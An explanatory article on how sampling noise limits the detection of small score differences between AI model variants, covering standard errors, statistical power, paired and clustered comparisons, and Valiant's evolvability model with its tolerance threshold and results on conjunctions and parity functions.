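# Tolerance Thresholds and Sampling Noise: How Small a Difference Between Model Variants Can Be Detected

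## Why can a better score fail to mean a better model?

A tolerance threshold is the smallest measured gain that counts as an improvement when someone compares two versions of something on limited evidence. People need one because of sampling noise, the part of a score that comes from luck in which cases were in the test. AI developers routinely face this problem when they choose which of two checkpoints to release. Checkpoints are copies of one model saved at different points in its training. Suppose both answer the same 1,000 questions, and the older one gets 81% right and the newer one 82%.

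The checkpoints are model variants, which are versions of one AI system being compared. Other examples are a copy with extra training, a copy compressed to use less computing power, and the same model with a reworded prompt. The 1,000 questions are an evaluation set, a fixed collection of cases with a way of marking each answer. The newer checkpoint got ten more of them right, but the older one could easily score higher on another 1,000 questions of the same kind.

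### True and empirical performance

The 82% is the newer checkpoint's empirical performance, its average score on a finite sample of cases. The person choosing wants to know its true performance, the average it would get over the whole distribution of cases, but nobody can observe that directly. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) assumes that the questions in a test are a random draw from a much larger, hypothetical population of possible questions. The test score is then an estimate of the population score, and ordinary statistical methods can be used to calculate how far off it is likely to be. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a plain-language summary of Miller's paper, calls this error the "luck of the draw".

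Treating test questions as a random draw from a larger set is an idealisation, since people write or collect them. Some assumption of this kind is hard to avoid, though, because without it a score describes only the 1,000 particular questions on the test. Occasionally that is enough, as when a company's chatbot will only ever face those same 1,000 questions. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, uses "benchmark accuracy" for performance on the fixed questions and "generalized accuracy" for performance on the wider universe of similar ones. When NIST tested a group of language models on a set of hard science questions, some pairs differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Claims about generalized accuracy are more uncertain because they have to allow for the choice of questions, and release decisions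 nearly always rest on such claims.

A model's score also depends on luck because the same model may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured this variation in coding agents, which are language models combined with software that lets them read files, edit code and run commands. The study ran each of twelve configurations of model, software and settings ten times on the same 500 programming tasks, for 60,000 attempts in all. The gap between a configuration's best and worst run was between 2.2 and 6.0 percentage points. One agent's score ranged from 21.4% to 26.4% without any change to the agent. Setting the sampling temperature to zero, which in theory makes a model repeat itself exactly, did not eliminate the spread.

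They conclude that a reported gain of 2 or 3 points from single runs may be noise. The range over ten runs is wider than the difference to expect between just two. For the agent whose scores ranged from 21.4% to 26.4%, two runs picked at random would differ by about 1.6 points on average. But these runs all used the same tasks, so that figure leaves out the variation due to which tasks were in the test. Published comparisons often ignore both run-to-run and task variation. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars*, a review of the statistical work in this area, found that evaluation pipelines often treat models as deterministic and that adoption of the available remedies is uneven.

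### The standard error

The size of the luck is easy to calculate for a test with right and wrong answers. Suppose the older checkpoint's true performance really is 81%. Each question then behaves like a weighted coin that comes up "right" with probability 0.81. Statisticians measure the unpredictability of such a coin by its variance, which is 0.81 × 0.19, or about 0.154. If the questions are independent of one another, their variances add up, so the number of right answers out of 1,000 has a variance of about 154. The square root of that, 12.4, is the typical chance error in the count. As a share of 1,000 questions, it is 1.24 percentage points. This is the standard error, and the general formula is

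standard error = √( p(1 − p) / n )

where p is the proportion of right answers and n is the number of questions. In practice nobody knows the true p, so evaluators put in the measured score.

A measured score lands within 1.96 standard errors of the true performance about 95% of the time. That gives a range of roughly 78.6% to 83.4% for the older checkpoint and 79.6% to 84.4% for the newer one. The standard error of the difference between them is √(1.24² + 1.21²), or about 1.74 points, which is larger than that of either score because both contribute to it. The observed gap of one point is a little over half of that. If the two checkpoints had the same true performance, a gap of at least one point in either direction would still appear in more than half of such comparisons.

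This treats the scores as if each checkpoint had answered a different set of 1,000 questions, but they all answered the same set. A paired comparison, which compares their answers question by question, can use this to reduce the error.

The standard error shrinks only with the square root of the number of questions. Going from 1,000 questions to 4,000 doubles the typical chance error in the count, from 12.4 answers to 24.8. Because the test is four times as long, the error as a share of the total falls by half, to 0.62 points. Detecting a difference half as large therefore takes four times as many questions, and detecting one a tenth as large takes a hundred times as many.

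Chance error is larger on short tests. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's account of training language models on one or a few graphics processors, reports a ranking based on 36 samples that came out in a different order once the test grew to 500. This is unsurprising, because for a model that gets about half the questions right, the standard error is 8.3 points at 36 questions and 2.2 at 500. The formula is also less reliable on short tests, because the 1.96 rule assumes that chance errors follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) argues that methods built on this assumption suit tests with thousands of questions but not small specialised ones. Its full title warns against using them with fewer than a few hundred questions.

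### Two kinds of mistake

The person choosing between the checkpoints can accept a change that does not help (a Type I error, or false positive) or miss a change that does (a Type II error, or false negative). A test's power is the probability that it detects a real difference of a given size. A test with 80% power for a three-point gain misses such a gain one time in five.

For a fixed number of questions, a stricter rule leads to fewer mistakes of the first kind and more of the second. Suppose the developer keeps the older checkpoint unless the newer one scores at least a set number of points higher. The table shows the effect of this rule on the 1,000-question test, using the standard error of 1.74 points.

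| Minimum measured gain | Chance of accepting a variant that is no better | Chance of accepting one that is truly 1 point better | Chance of accepting one that is truly 1 point worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 50% | 72% | 28% |
| 1 point | 28% | 50% | 12% |
| 2 points | 12% | 28% | 4% |
| 3.4 points | 2.5% | 8% | 0.6% |

The first row is the rule "release whichever scored higher". It accepts most real improvements, but it also accepts a useless change half the time and a harmful one more than a quarter of the time. The last row is the conventional standard of statistical significance, which allows a 5% risk of declaring a difference, in either direction, where none exists. It rejects nearly every bad change, but it also misses a real one-point gain about eleven times in twelve (a power of 8%). No row does well at both accepting improvements and rejecting bad changes, and no other threshold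 would, because the test provides too little information. With 16,000 questions, a measured gain of 0.85 points would meet the same 5% standard, and the power to detect a true one-point gain would rise to about 63%.

Finding no significant difference between two variants is weak evidence that they are equally good. A short test will usually find none even when they differ.

Official guidance now covers part of this problem. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is by NAAIMES, a network of nine countries and the European Union that works on measuring advanced AI. It advises evaluators to consider how the number of test items affects statistical power, and to weigh that power against their budget. It does not cover how to interpret results, so it does not tell a developer how large a measured gain should be to count as a real improvement.

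### A threshold in a theory of evolution

Every rule for selecting by score has a threshold, even if it is zero. *PACE* (2026), which studies AI agents that revise their own instructions, describes the rule of keeping any measured gain as near-universal, and warns that an agent following it will keep modifying itself in response to noise even when no real improvement is available. Other rules use a round number. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) tests compressed and otherwise altered models for losses, and one of the simple rules it uses for comparison flags any measured drop of more than two points. A threshold makes sense only relative to the noise it has to exceed, and two points is large compared with the noise on a test of 25,000 questions but small compared with the noise on a test of 100.

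Leslie Valiant, a computer scientist at Harvard, built that relation into a mathematical model of biological evolution. Valiant (2009), in *Evolvability*, asks which biological mechanisms could evolve in populations of realistic size over realistic periods of time. The model treats evolution as a kind of learning. An organism meets a series of conditions and responds to each in one of two ways. Its benefit is +1 if the response matches the ideal one for that condition, and −1 if it does not. Its true performance is the average benefit over all the conditions it might meet, weighted by how often each occurs:

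Perf(r) = Σ f(x) · r(x) · D(x)

Here f(x) is the ideal response to condition x, r(x) is the organism's response, and D(x) is the probability of meeting x. Responses are +1 or −1, so their product is +1 when the two agree and −1 when they differ. Empirical performance is the average of this product over s conditions drawn at random. It runs from −1 to 1 and equals test accuracy minus the error rate, so an accuracy of 81% becomes 0.81 − 0.19 = 0.62, and 82% becomes 0.64.

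Selection in this model depends only on empirical performance, so Valiant counts a mutation as beneficial only if its measured gain is at least a tolerance, t, large enough to be "reliably distinguished from a zero increase in performance".

To show that a given tolerance is large enough, Valiant relies on a result that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963. In words, the Hoeffding bound says that the average of many independent measurements is unlikely to stray far from its expected value, and that the chance of a large error falls exponentially as measurements accumulate. For s independent measurements, each between a and b, the probability that their average exceeds its expected value by more than δ is at most

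exp( −2sδ² / (b − a)² )

and the same limit applies to falling short by more than δ. On a test scored 0 or 1 per question, b − a equals 1. With 1,000 questions, the probability that a score overstates true performance by more than five points is then at most 0.7%. For three points the limit is 17%, and for one point it is 82%, which is barely a guarantee at all. To push the one-point figure down to 5% would take about 15,000 questions.

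The bound is cautious. For a checkpoint with a true performance of 81%, the chance of a three-point overstatement is about 0.8% under the normal approximation, far below the bound's 17% ceiling. But the bound does not assume a normal distribution and holds for samples of any size, which suits a theory that has to cover every starting point and every target in a class. It also follows the same square-root law as the standard error. Because s multiplies δ², halving the margin requires four times as many measurements, whether they are an organism's experiences or a model's answers to test questions.

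How far the likeness extends beyond that arithmetic is an open question. Valiant assumes, for example, that each variant meets its own fresh sample of conditions, whereas developers tend to reuse one set of questions. No published work appears to apply Valiant's tolerance to the comparison of AI model variants. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) comes closest. It requires a self-modifying system to beat its current version by a set margin on separate validation data before keeping a change. The paper uses PAC learning, the standard mathematical account of learning from random examples. Valiant showed that evolvability is a restricted case of PAC learning, but the paper's review of related work does not mention evolvability. Comparing Valiant's tolerance with AI developers' thresholds therefore joins two separate literatures. Valiant's paper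 is about organisms and does not address how to choose between checkpoints.

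## How does Valiant's model decide that a mutation is beneficial?

Valiant's model specifies which mutations are available, how much experience goes into each measurement, and how large the tolerance, t, may be. These definitions are exact enough to prove that selection can reach some kinds of target in a realistic time and cannot reach others, whatever the tolerance.

### The target and the current hypothesis

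An organism's circumstances consist of n variables, x1 to xn, each either true (+1) or false (−1). In a cell, x1 might be true when the cell is making a particular protein, and the ideal function, f, might specify when the cell should make another protein. The organism's response function, r, is its current hypothesis, and nothing in the process has direct access to f.

True performance is the correlation between r and f, so it is 0 if r does no better than a coin toss. The s conditions used to measure a score are called experiences.

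Valiant defines evolvability for classes of ideal functions rather than single functions. A class is evolvable if one fixed mutation procedure can reach any function in it from any starting hypothesis. Reaching a function means achieving true performance above 1 − ε with probability greater than 1 − ε, where ε is a small allowance for error. The number of generations, variants per generation and experiences per variant must all be polynomial in n and 1/ε, meaning they grow no faster than some fixed power of those quantities. With n = 50 variables, n³ is 125,000, while 2^n, which is exponential, is about 10^15. Valiant considers exponentially many variants impractical for real populations.

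### One generation of mutation and selection

Each generation starts from the current hypothesis r and goes through four steps.

1. Mutation generates a neighbourhood of variants. The neighbourhood always includes r itself, and its size is at most polynomial, because a limited population can try only a limited number of variants at once.
2. Every variant r′ meets its own s experiences, which give it a measured score v(r′).
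3. Variants with v(r′) ≥ v(r) + t form a set called Bene, for beneficial. Variants that fall short of that mark but still have v(r′) ≥ v(r) − t form a set called Neut, for neutral. Anything lower is deleterious and does not survive.
4. If Bene contains at least one variant, the next hypothesis is a random draw from Bene. If Bene is empty, the next hypothesis is a random draw from Neut.

In either draw, a variant's chance of being chosen is proportional to how often mutation produces it. Neut always contains r itself, so there is always a candidate to draw. A draw from Neut can replace r with a slightly worse variant, which matters if such losses accumulate.

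Because Bene takes priority over the neutral set, no neutral variant, however common, can survive while a beneficial one is available. Within Bene, a variant that barely exceeds the tolerance has the same chance of surviving as one that far exceeds it, if mutation produces them equally often.

### Why the tolerance has limits on both sides

Sampling noise sets the lower limit on t. The square-root law implies that distinguishing a gain of t from zero takes roughly 1/t² experiences. If t were as small as 2^(−n), an organism with n = 50 variables would need about 10^30 experiences to test a single mutation. Valiant therefore requires t to be at least an inverse polynomial, which is one divided by some fixed power of n and 1/ε, so that the number of experiences stays polynomial.

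The tolerance t also has an upper limit because a larger t demands stronger evidence of a gain but lets larger losses pass as neutral. Scores run from −1 to 1, so with t = 2 no mutation could ever be deleterious. A mutation procedure could then put some convenient starting hypothesis in every neighbourhood and jump back to it however much performance fell. Valiant wanted evolution to succeed from any starting point, so that it can continue when the target changes, and such resets would defeat that purpose.

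The tolerance may vary from one hypothesis to the next, but only between two limits that are "polynomially related", meaning that some fixed power of the upper limit is no greater than the lower one. For example, 1/n² and 1/n⁴ are polynomially related because the square of 1/n² is 1/n⁴. Limits of 1/2 and 1/n⁴ don't qualify, since any fixed power of 1/2 is a constant and 1/n⁴ eventually falls below it as n grows.

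Valiant's model uses a single tolerance to set both how large a gain must be to count as beneficial and how large a loss can be accepted. Developers who compare model variants can set these two thresholds separately. For example, they can require a gain of two points before adopting a change for its performance alone, but accept a loss of half a point in return for a cheaper model.

### An example with three variables that matter

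Suppose there are ten variables, each independently true half the time, so that every combination is equally likely (the uniform distribution). Suppose also that the ideal response is true only when x1, x2 and x3 are all true. A function that requires every variable on a list to be true is called a monotone conjunction, and this one is written x1x2x3.

Suppose the starting hypothesis is "always true". The ideal response is true in one case out of eight, so this hypothesis is right in 1/8 of cases and wrong in 7/8. Its true performance is 0.125 − 0.875 = −0.75.

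A mutation that adds x4, which has nothing to do with the target, changes the hypothesis to "true whenever x4 is true". This agrees with the target exactly half the time, so its performance is 0. Adding x1 instead, which does belong to the target, gives agreement in 5/8 of cases and a performance of 0.25. The gains are 0.75 for the irrelevant variable and 1.00 for the relevant one.

Both are far above any sensible tolerance, so both go into Bene. Valiant's mutation procedure makes all ten single-variable additions equally likely. Seven of the variables are irrelevant, so the first step adds an irrelevant variable 70% of the time.

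The irrelevant variable helps because the starting hypothesis gives "true" far too often. Any added condition makes it give "false" more often, and "false" is usually right. Diochnos, in *On the Evolution of Monotone Conjunctions*, derives a formula that covers every such case. Under the uniform distribution it becomes

Perf = 1 − 2^(1−m−k) − 2^(1−m−u) + 2^(2−m−k−u)

where m is the number of target variables already in the hypothesis, k is the number of irrelevant ones in it, and u is the number of target variables still missing. The table uses the formula to follow one possible path from the starting hypothesis to the target.

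| Hypothesis | Target variables present | Irrelevant variables | Target variables missing | True performance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| always true | 0 | 0 | 3 | −0.75 | 12.5% |
| x4 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 50% |
| x1x4 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.50 | 75% |
| x1x2x4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 87.5% |
| x1x2x3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 100% |

The last step swaps x4 for x3, which undoes the early detour. Diochnos's analysis also shows that adding an irrelevant variable improves performance while two or more target variables are missing, makes no difference when exactly one is missing, and lowers performance when none is. The same mutation can thus be beneficial, neutral or deleterious depending on the hypothesis it modifies. A beneficial mutation raises measured performance above that of the current hypothesis, but it need not bring the hypothesis any closer in form to the target.

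### The theorem for monotone conjunctions

Valiant proves that monotone conjunctions are evolvable under the uniform distribution. The proof limits hypotheses to q variables, where q is the base-2 logarithm of n/ε plus a constant, rounded up. Longer hypotheses are unnecessary because a target conjunction of more than q variables is false nearly all the time, and so is a hypothesis of about q variables, which therefore performs well against it.

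Mutations can add one variable, remove one, or swap one for another, which gives a neighbourhood of about n² variants. Valiant goes through each kind of mutation and works out its effect on true performance. The result is a gap. Every mutation either improves true performance by at least 2^(−2q) or does not improve it at all. The tolerance sits in the middle of that gap, at half the smallest gain:

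t = 2^(−2q−1), with s = t^(−3) experiences per variant.

With that many experiences, a measurement almost never puts a real improvement below the tolerance or a useless mutation above it. While any target variable is missing from the hypothesis, some beneficial mutation will add it. Bene is therefore not empty, so selection never chooses from Neut, and mutations that would lose a target variable cannot survive. Once all the target variables are in place, the only beneficial mutations are those that remove irrelevant variables. The process takes on the order of n·log(n/ε) generations. Starting hypotheses longer than q first need a phase with a larger tolerance, in which variables drop out as neutral changes.

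For q = 3, the smallest guaranteed gain is 1/64, so t = 1/128 and s = 128³, or about 2.1 million experiences for each variant. Each additional variable multiplies s by 64, so at q = 10 each variant needs 2^63 experiences, about 9 × 10^18. Valiant gives the general growth rate as the sixth power of n/ε. This is polynomial and so counts as feasible in the theory, which separates polynomial from exponential growth but does not identify the test that needs the fewest experiences.

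Diochnos's rule needs only about (1/t²)·ln(n/δ) experiences per variant, where δ is the permitted probability of failure, so the number grows with the square of 1/t rather than the cube. Valiant's guaranteed gain of 1/64 is also cautious. When neither the hypothesis nor the target has more than three variables, Diochnos's formula puts the smallest real improvement at 1/16, four times as large. Knowing the size of the real improvements can reduce the number of experiences more than refining the statistics does. With a tolerance of 1/32, the same cubic rule would require about 33,000 experiences instead of 2.1 million.

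### A correction to the constant

The proof relies on the Hoeffding bound, which depends on the width of each measurement's range. Valiant sets this width at 2, which is right for a single benefit of +1 or −1. But selection compares two scores, and the difference between two such benefits can range from −2 to 2, a width of 4.

For q = 3, the probability that a mutation with a true gain of 2t measures below t is at most e^(−64), or about 10^(−28), if the width is 2. If the data are treated as s differences of width 4, the bound is e^(−16), or about one in nine million. The general form of the bound, which MathWorld's *Hoeffding Inequality* states for variables with separate ranges, gives a figure tighter than e^(−16). Each variant has its own experiences, so the comparison uses 2s independent scores of width 2, and the probability is at most e^(−32), or about 10^(−14).

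The theorem still holds, because all three probabilities are negligible and a larger constant in the definition of q makes up the difference for every n and ε. The slip would matter more to someone working out how many cases to collect. The exponent is proportional to s, so restoring the intended guarantee takes twice as many experiences per variant by the tighter calculation and four times as many by the simpler one.

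### A gain equal to the tolerance passes only half the time

The proof sets the smallest real gain at 2t rather than t because a mutation with a true gain of exactly t would pass only about half the time. Its measured gain is t plus some chance error, and the error is about as likely to be negative as positive. Collecting more experiences makes the error smaller but doesn't change those odds, so no sample size fixes the problem. The same problem affects every rule of this type.

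The table shows the chance, under the normal approximation, that a mutation passes when the tolerance is two or eight standard errors of the measured difference.

| True gain | Chance of passing if t is 2 standard errors | Chance of passing if t is 8 standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3% | practically 0% |
| t/2 | 16% | 0.003% |
| t | 50% | 50% |
| 1.5t | 84% | 99.997% |
| 2t | 97.7% | practically 100% |

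A tolerance of t = 1/128 equals two standard errors at about 131,000 experiences per variant, and eight at Valiant's 2.1 million. These figures assume that both variants perform near zero, where the noise is greatest. The extra experiences make the boundary sharper but don't move it. With a tolerance of t, the rule reliably rejects gains near zero and reliably accepts gains near 2t, while the outcome for gains in between depends partly on chance.

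Kanade, Valiant and Vaughan (2010), in *Evolution with Drifting Targets*, turn this into a general recipe. They consider any neighbourhood in which every hypothesis that is not yet close to ideal has at least one variant with some guaranteed minimum gain. They set the tolerance at half that minimum, so the guaranteed gain is again 2t. The number of experiences per variant is at least

s = (32/t²) · ln(2pg/ε)

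where p is a limit on the number of variants in a neighbourhood and g is the number of generations. The logarithm is the price of making many comparisons, since all p·g of them have to come out right together. By the Hoeffding bound, a sample of this size keeps every measured score within t/4 of the truth, except with probability at most ε. The measured difference between two variants is then within t/2 of the true difference. A mutation with a true gain of 2t will measure at least 1.5t and pass, while anything that passes must have a true gain of at least t/2. Bene is never empty, and every member of it is a real improvement.

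The factor of two also applies to tests of AI models, though the units differ. Performance is twice the accuracy, minus one, so a gain of 0.04 in performance is a gain of 2 percentage points in accuracy. The tolerance of 1/128 is about 0.4 points of accuracy, and the gain that can be reliably detected with it is about 0.8 points. Converting accuracy to performance doubles both gains and standard errors, so the probabilities in the table stay the same.

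When the two checkpoints were compared on a 1,000-question test, the standard error of the difference was 1.74 points, so a measured gain of 3.4 points met the conventional standard of significance. A checkpoint that is truly 3.4 points better would meet that standard only half the time, and it would have to be about 6.8 points better to meet it 97.5% of the time. A developer who says "our test can detect a 3.4-point improvement" based on the threshold alone is claiming about twice the sensitivity that the test has, if "detect" means "detect nearly always". The developer can instead choose the smallest gain worth detecting, set the threshold at half of it, and use a test large enough that a measured gain at the threshold would be significant.

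### How much depends on the exact rule

Several features of Valiant's rule look arbitrary. The tolerance can change with the hypothesis, the choice within Bene ignores the size of the gain, and the boundary between the sets is sharp. The computer scientist Vitaly Feldman examined whether these features affect which classes are evolvable. His paper *Robustness of Evolvability* proves that every class evolvable with a varying tolerance is also evolvable with a fixed tolerance that depends on n and ε but not on the current hypothesis.

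The same is true of a rule that keeps only variants whose measured performance is within t of the best in the neighbourhood. This rule is closer to what developers do when they pick the top scorer from a batch. Valiant had already shown one half of the equivalence by using a series of ordinary steps to imitate a search for the best variant. Each step looks for a measured improvement of at least t/2 on a new sample. True performance can rise by at most 2 in total, and with overwhelming probability the measured improvements add up to no more than 3, so the search ends within 6/t steps. The hypothesis has to carry a record of where the search started so that mutation can keep generating variants of the original.

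Feldman also covers smooth rules, in which a variant's chance of survival rises gradually with its performance instead of jumping from zero at a threshold. The rule only has to favour a noticeably better variant by a modest factor. This result is weaker than the others because it guarantees success only from one particular starting hypothesis.

The way performance is scored matters more. More classes, including conjunctions, become evolvable if responses can take any value between −1 and 1 and the score penalises the square of the error. *Distribution-Independent Evolvability of Linear Threshold Functions* (Feldman, 2011) shows that no single procedure can evolve conjunctions for every distribution of conditions under Valiant's original scoring, so Valiant's theorem, which covers only the uniform distribution, could not be extended to all distributions under that scoring. *A Complete Characterization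 of Statistical Query Learning with Applications to Evolvability* (Feldman, 2010) gives a simple mutation procedure that, with squared error, evolves conjunctions for every distribution and never needs performance to drop along the way.

These equivalences concern what is possible with polynomial resources. The choice of threshold can still matter to a developer with 1,000 questions, because two rules can make the same classes evolvable even when one needs a million times more data than the other.

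### Learning from approximate correlations

The equivalences all come from one result, which connects evolution to a restricted kind of learning. In the statistical query model, introduced by the computer scientist Michael Kearns, a learner asks questions about the examples as a whole, such as "how often is x1 true when the right answer is true?", and never sees individual examples. Each answer may be off by up to a stated tolerance, τ. A correlational statistical query is a narrower kind of query, in which the learner proposes a function and receives only its approximate correlation with the target.

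Measuring a variant's performance is a correlational query, so anything that can evolve can also be learned with such queries. Feldman proved the converse in 2008, and Reyzin's survey *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms* (2020) outlines the argument. Feldman first reduces every query to a yes-or-no question about whether some function φ correlates with the target above a threshold. Feldman then designs a mutation that makes the organism respond as φ would in a small fraction of cases. If φ correlates well enough with the target, the mutation raises performance by more than t and survives; if not, a variant without it survives. The surviving hypothesis therefore contains a record of the answer. After enough generations, it holds the answers to all the learner's queries, and a final mutation switches to the function that the learner would have produced.

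The translation is useful for proving limits. If a class cannot be learned from approximate correlations, then no mutation procedure, polynomial sample size or permitted tolerance can make it evolvable. The translation does not realistically describe organisms, and Diochnos notes that it is often neither the most efficient method nor the most intuitive.

### Why parity functions defeat every such rule

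Parity functions are the standard example. A parity function is true when an odd number of the variables in a chosen set are true. With the set {x1, x3, x4}, for instance, it is true when exactly one or all three of those variables are true. For n variables there are 2^n possible sets, and evolution has to find the right one.

Under the uniform distribution, any two different parity functions have a correlation of exactly zero. At least one variable is in one function's set but not in the other's. Flipping that variable reverses the value of one function and leaves the other unchanged. The possible conditions therefore form pairs, each with one agreement and one disagreement, which cancel out.

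So partial progress does not raise a parity hypothesis's score. If the target depends on 20 variables, a hypothesis with 19 of them scores 0, the same as one with none, and only the complete set scores 1. With conjunctions, a partly correct hypothesis can score between 0 and 1. For example, x1x4 scores 0.5 against the target x1x2x3, so selection can improve the hypothesis gradually.

Hypotheses of some other form do not help much. For any function with values between −1 and 1, the squares of its correlations with all 2^n parity functions add up to at most 1, so at most 10,000 of those correlations can be as large as 0.01. With 50 variables there are about 10^15 parity functions, and a measurement of zero, accurate to within 0.01, rules out at most 10,000 of them. Ruling them all out would take about 110 billion measurements. Greater accuracy lets each measurement rule out more candidates,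 but the number of experiences it needs grows at the same rate, so the total number of experiences stays exponential in n. Reyzin gives a short proof of the more general version, in which the functions only need to be nearly uncorrelated.

Simulations agree with the theory. In *Simulating Evolvability as a Learning Algorithm* (2025), no parity run reached its target when only beneficial mutations could survive.

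The result is striking because parity functions are easy to learn from individual examples. Each example gives one linear equation about which variables are in the set, and Gaussian elimination, the school method for solving simultaneous equations, finds the answer once there are about n independent equations. For 50 variables, a few dozen examples are usually enough. The examples contain the information needed to find the set, but averaging the results into a single score discards it, and no choice of t can recover it.

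Valiant accepts that parity looks biologically unnatural but replies that the theory predicts this, since evolution could not depend on a class that it cannot reach. Similar limits apply to more ordinary functions. Valiant's result for conjunctions raised the question of whether evolution could also reach monotone DNF (disjunctive normal form) formulas, which combine several conjunctions, as in "x1 and x2, or x3 and x4 and x5". Evolution cannot reach DNF formulas that allow "not", because they can imitate small parity functions. Monotone formulas cannot imitate them, and whether evolution could reach these formulas stayed an open question for years.

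In *Non-Evolvability of Monotone DNF under the Uniform Distribution*, Foroughmand-Araabi, Goliaei and Golla (2026) settled the question by proving that monotone DNF formulas are not evolvable either. They construct families of formulas that are almost uncorrelated with one another once their common average is subtracted, so measuring performance gives very little information about which formula is the target. Getting within 1% error requires the number of measurements divided by the square of their tolerance to grow faster than any power of n, even with unlimited computing time. They checked the core of the proof in Lean, a computer proof checker. As with parity, the obstacle is specific to learning from aggregate scores, so the proof does not rule out an efficient method that learns monotone DNF formulas from individual labelled examples.

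## How small a difference between two models can a test set reveal?

Averaging a variant's results into one score discards the record of which questions it got right. When two variants answer the same questions, using that record can reduce the smallest detectable difference by half or more.

### Comparing answers question by question

The two checkpoints that scored 81% and 82% answered the same 1,000 questions. On most questions, both succeeded or both failed, so those questions don't contribute to the difference in scores. Suppose the newer checkpoint got 55 questions right that the older one missed, and the older one got 45 right that the newer one missed. These 100 questions account for the entire ten-answer gap. The discordance rate is the share of questions that one variant gets right and the other gets wrong. Here it is 10%.

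To find the chance error in the gap, give each question +1 if only the newer checkpoint got it right, −1 if only the older one did, and 0 otherwise. If b is the share of +1s and c the share of −1s, the average is b − c, which is the difference in accuracy. The average of the squares is b + c, since +1 and −1 both square to 1. The variance is therefore b + c − (b − c)². For close variants the last term is tiny (0.0001 in this example, next to 0.10), which leaves

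paired standard error ≈ √( d / n )

where d is the discordance rate, b + c. With d = 0.10 and n = 1,000, the standard error is 1.0 point.

For independent samples, where each variant answers a separate set of questions, the standard error is √( 2p(1 − p) / n ) when both variants have accuracy p. That gives the earlier figure of 1.74 points for these checkpoints and 2.24 points at 50% accuracy. The two formulas agree if d = 2p(1 − p), which is how often two equally accurate models would disagree if their successes were statistically independent. At about 81% accuracy, that is 30% of questions. Using the independent formula for these checkpoints therefore amounts to assuming 300 disagreements when there are only 100.

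Miller recommends paired comparisons whenever practical, because even unrelated models tend to do poorly on the same questions. Outsiders cannot make a paired comparison from two published accuracies alone, so Miller also asks developers to publish the paired differences, their standard errors and the correlation between the models' scores.

The benefit of pairing depends on how alike the models are. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, as a rule of thumb on many tests, the variance of a paired difference is about p(1 − p), where p is accuracy. This is half the variance for independent samples. At 50% accuracy, it means that exactly one of the two models is right on about 25% of questions. Two versions of the same model can disagree much less often.

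### From the threshold to the detectable difference

At the 5% level, the significance threshold is 1.96 standard errors, and a true difference of exactly that size passes only half the time. To pass 80% of the time, it has to lie another 0.84 standard errors above the threshold, because a normally distributed error falls more than 0.84 standard errors below its average one time in five. So

minimum detectable difference = (1.96 + 0.84) × standard error ≈ 2.8 × standard error

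The table applies this to a test of 1,000 questions. The last column shows how many questions are needed to detect a true one-point difference with the same power.

| Comparison | Standard error | Significance threshold | Minimum detectable difference | Questions needed for 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent samples, 50% accuracy | 2.2 points | 4.4 points | 6.3 points | 39,200 |
| Paired, 25% discordance | 1.6 | 3.1 | 4.4 | 19,600 |
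| Paired, 10% discordance | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 7,850 |
| Paired, 5% discordance | 0.7 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 3,920 |

Even with pairing, the 55 to 45 split between the two checkpoints is well short of significance, which would require a split of about 60 to 40.

The significance threshold and the minimum detectable difference are related much as t and 2t are in Valiant's model. If the threshold is t, the minimum detectable difference is 1.43t. This is less than 2t because 80% power is usually enough for an evaluator making a single comparison, while a run of evolution needs every comparison in a long series to be correct.

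Variants in Valiant's model do not share experiences, so the independent formula applies to them. Sharing would reduce the number of experiences needed. In the earlier example with the target x1x2x3, adding x2 to the hypothesis x1x4 changes the response in only one of eight conditions. Measuring that gain on shared conditions would take about 37% as many experiences as measuring it on independent ones, for the same standard error.

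Solving the formula for n gives the number of questions to collect:

n = 7.85 × (variance of the paired difference) / (difference to detect)²

Miller suggests calculating this before running a test, since the test may be too short to be worth running. In one example, graded scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the correlation between the models is 0.5. Miller gets a paired variance of 1/9, concludes that detecting a three-point difference takes 969 questions, and advises that new tests have at least 1,000. The variance should be 1/12, because the two models contribute 1/12 each and the correlation removes 1/12, so the correct number is 727 questions. The advice is still sensible, since the example leaves out run-to-run variation, which would raise the requirement.

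### Questions that come in groups

These formulas assume that the questions are independent. Reading tests often ask several questions about one passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage may get all of them wrong. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, a method from the social sciences. For each pair of questions about the same passage, the calculation multiplies the two scores' deviations from the overall average and adds the product to the variance. If scores within a passage are unrelated, the products cancel out and the standard error stays the same. If they always rise and fall together, each passage counts as a single question.

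The correction can be large. On results from Anthropic's models, it raised the standard error on DROP, a reading test, from 0.44 to 1.34 points, roughly what a test with a ninth as many questions would give. The error rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points on MGSM, which poses the same maths problems in several languages, but only from 0.46 to 0.51 on RACE-H, another reading test. The same correction works for paired comparisons, where it accounts for clustering in the differences between two models. If both variants fail on a difficult passage, they don't differ there, so that passage doesn't add to the clustering.

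### Asking the same question more than once

Wang distinguishes prediction noise, which is the variation between a model's attempts at the same question, from data noise, which is the variation due to the choice of questions. The two variances add up to the total variance.

Averaging several answers per question reduces only prediction noise. In Miller's example, the chance of success varies evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions, and prediction noise makes up two thirds of the variance. Two answers per question cut the total variance by a third, four cut it by half, and no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds. For some multiple-choice tests, evaluators can use the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer instead of sampling repeated answers.

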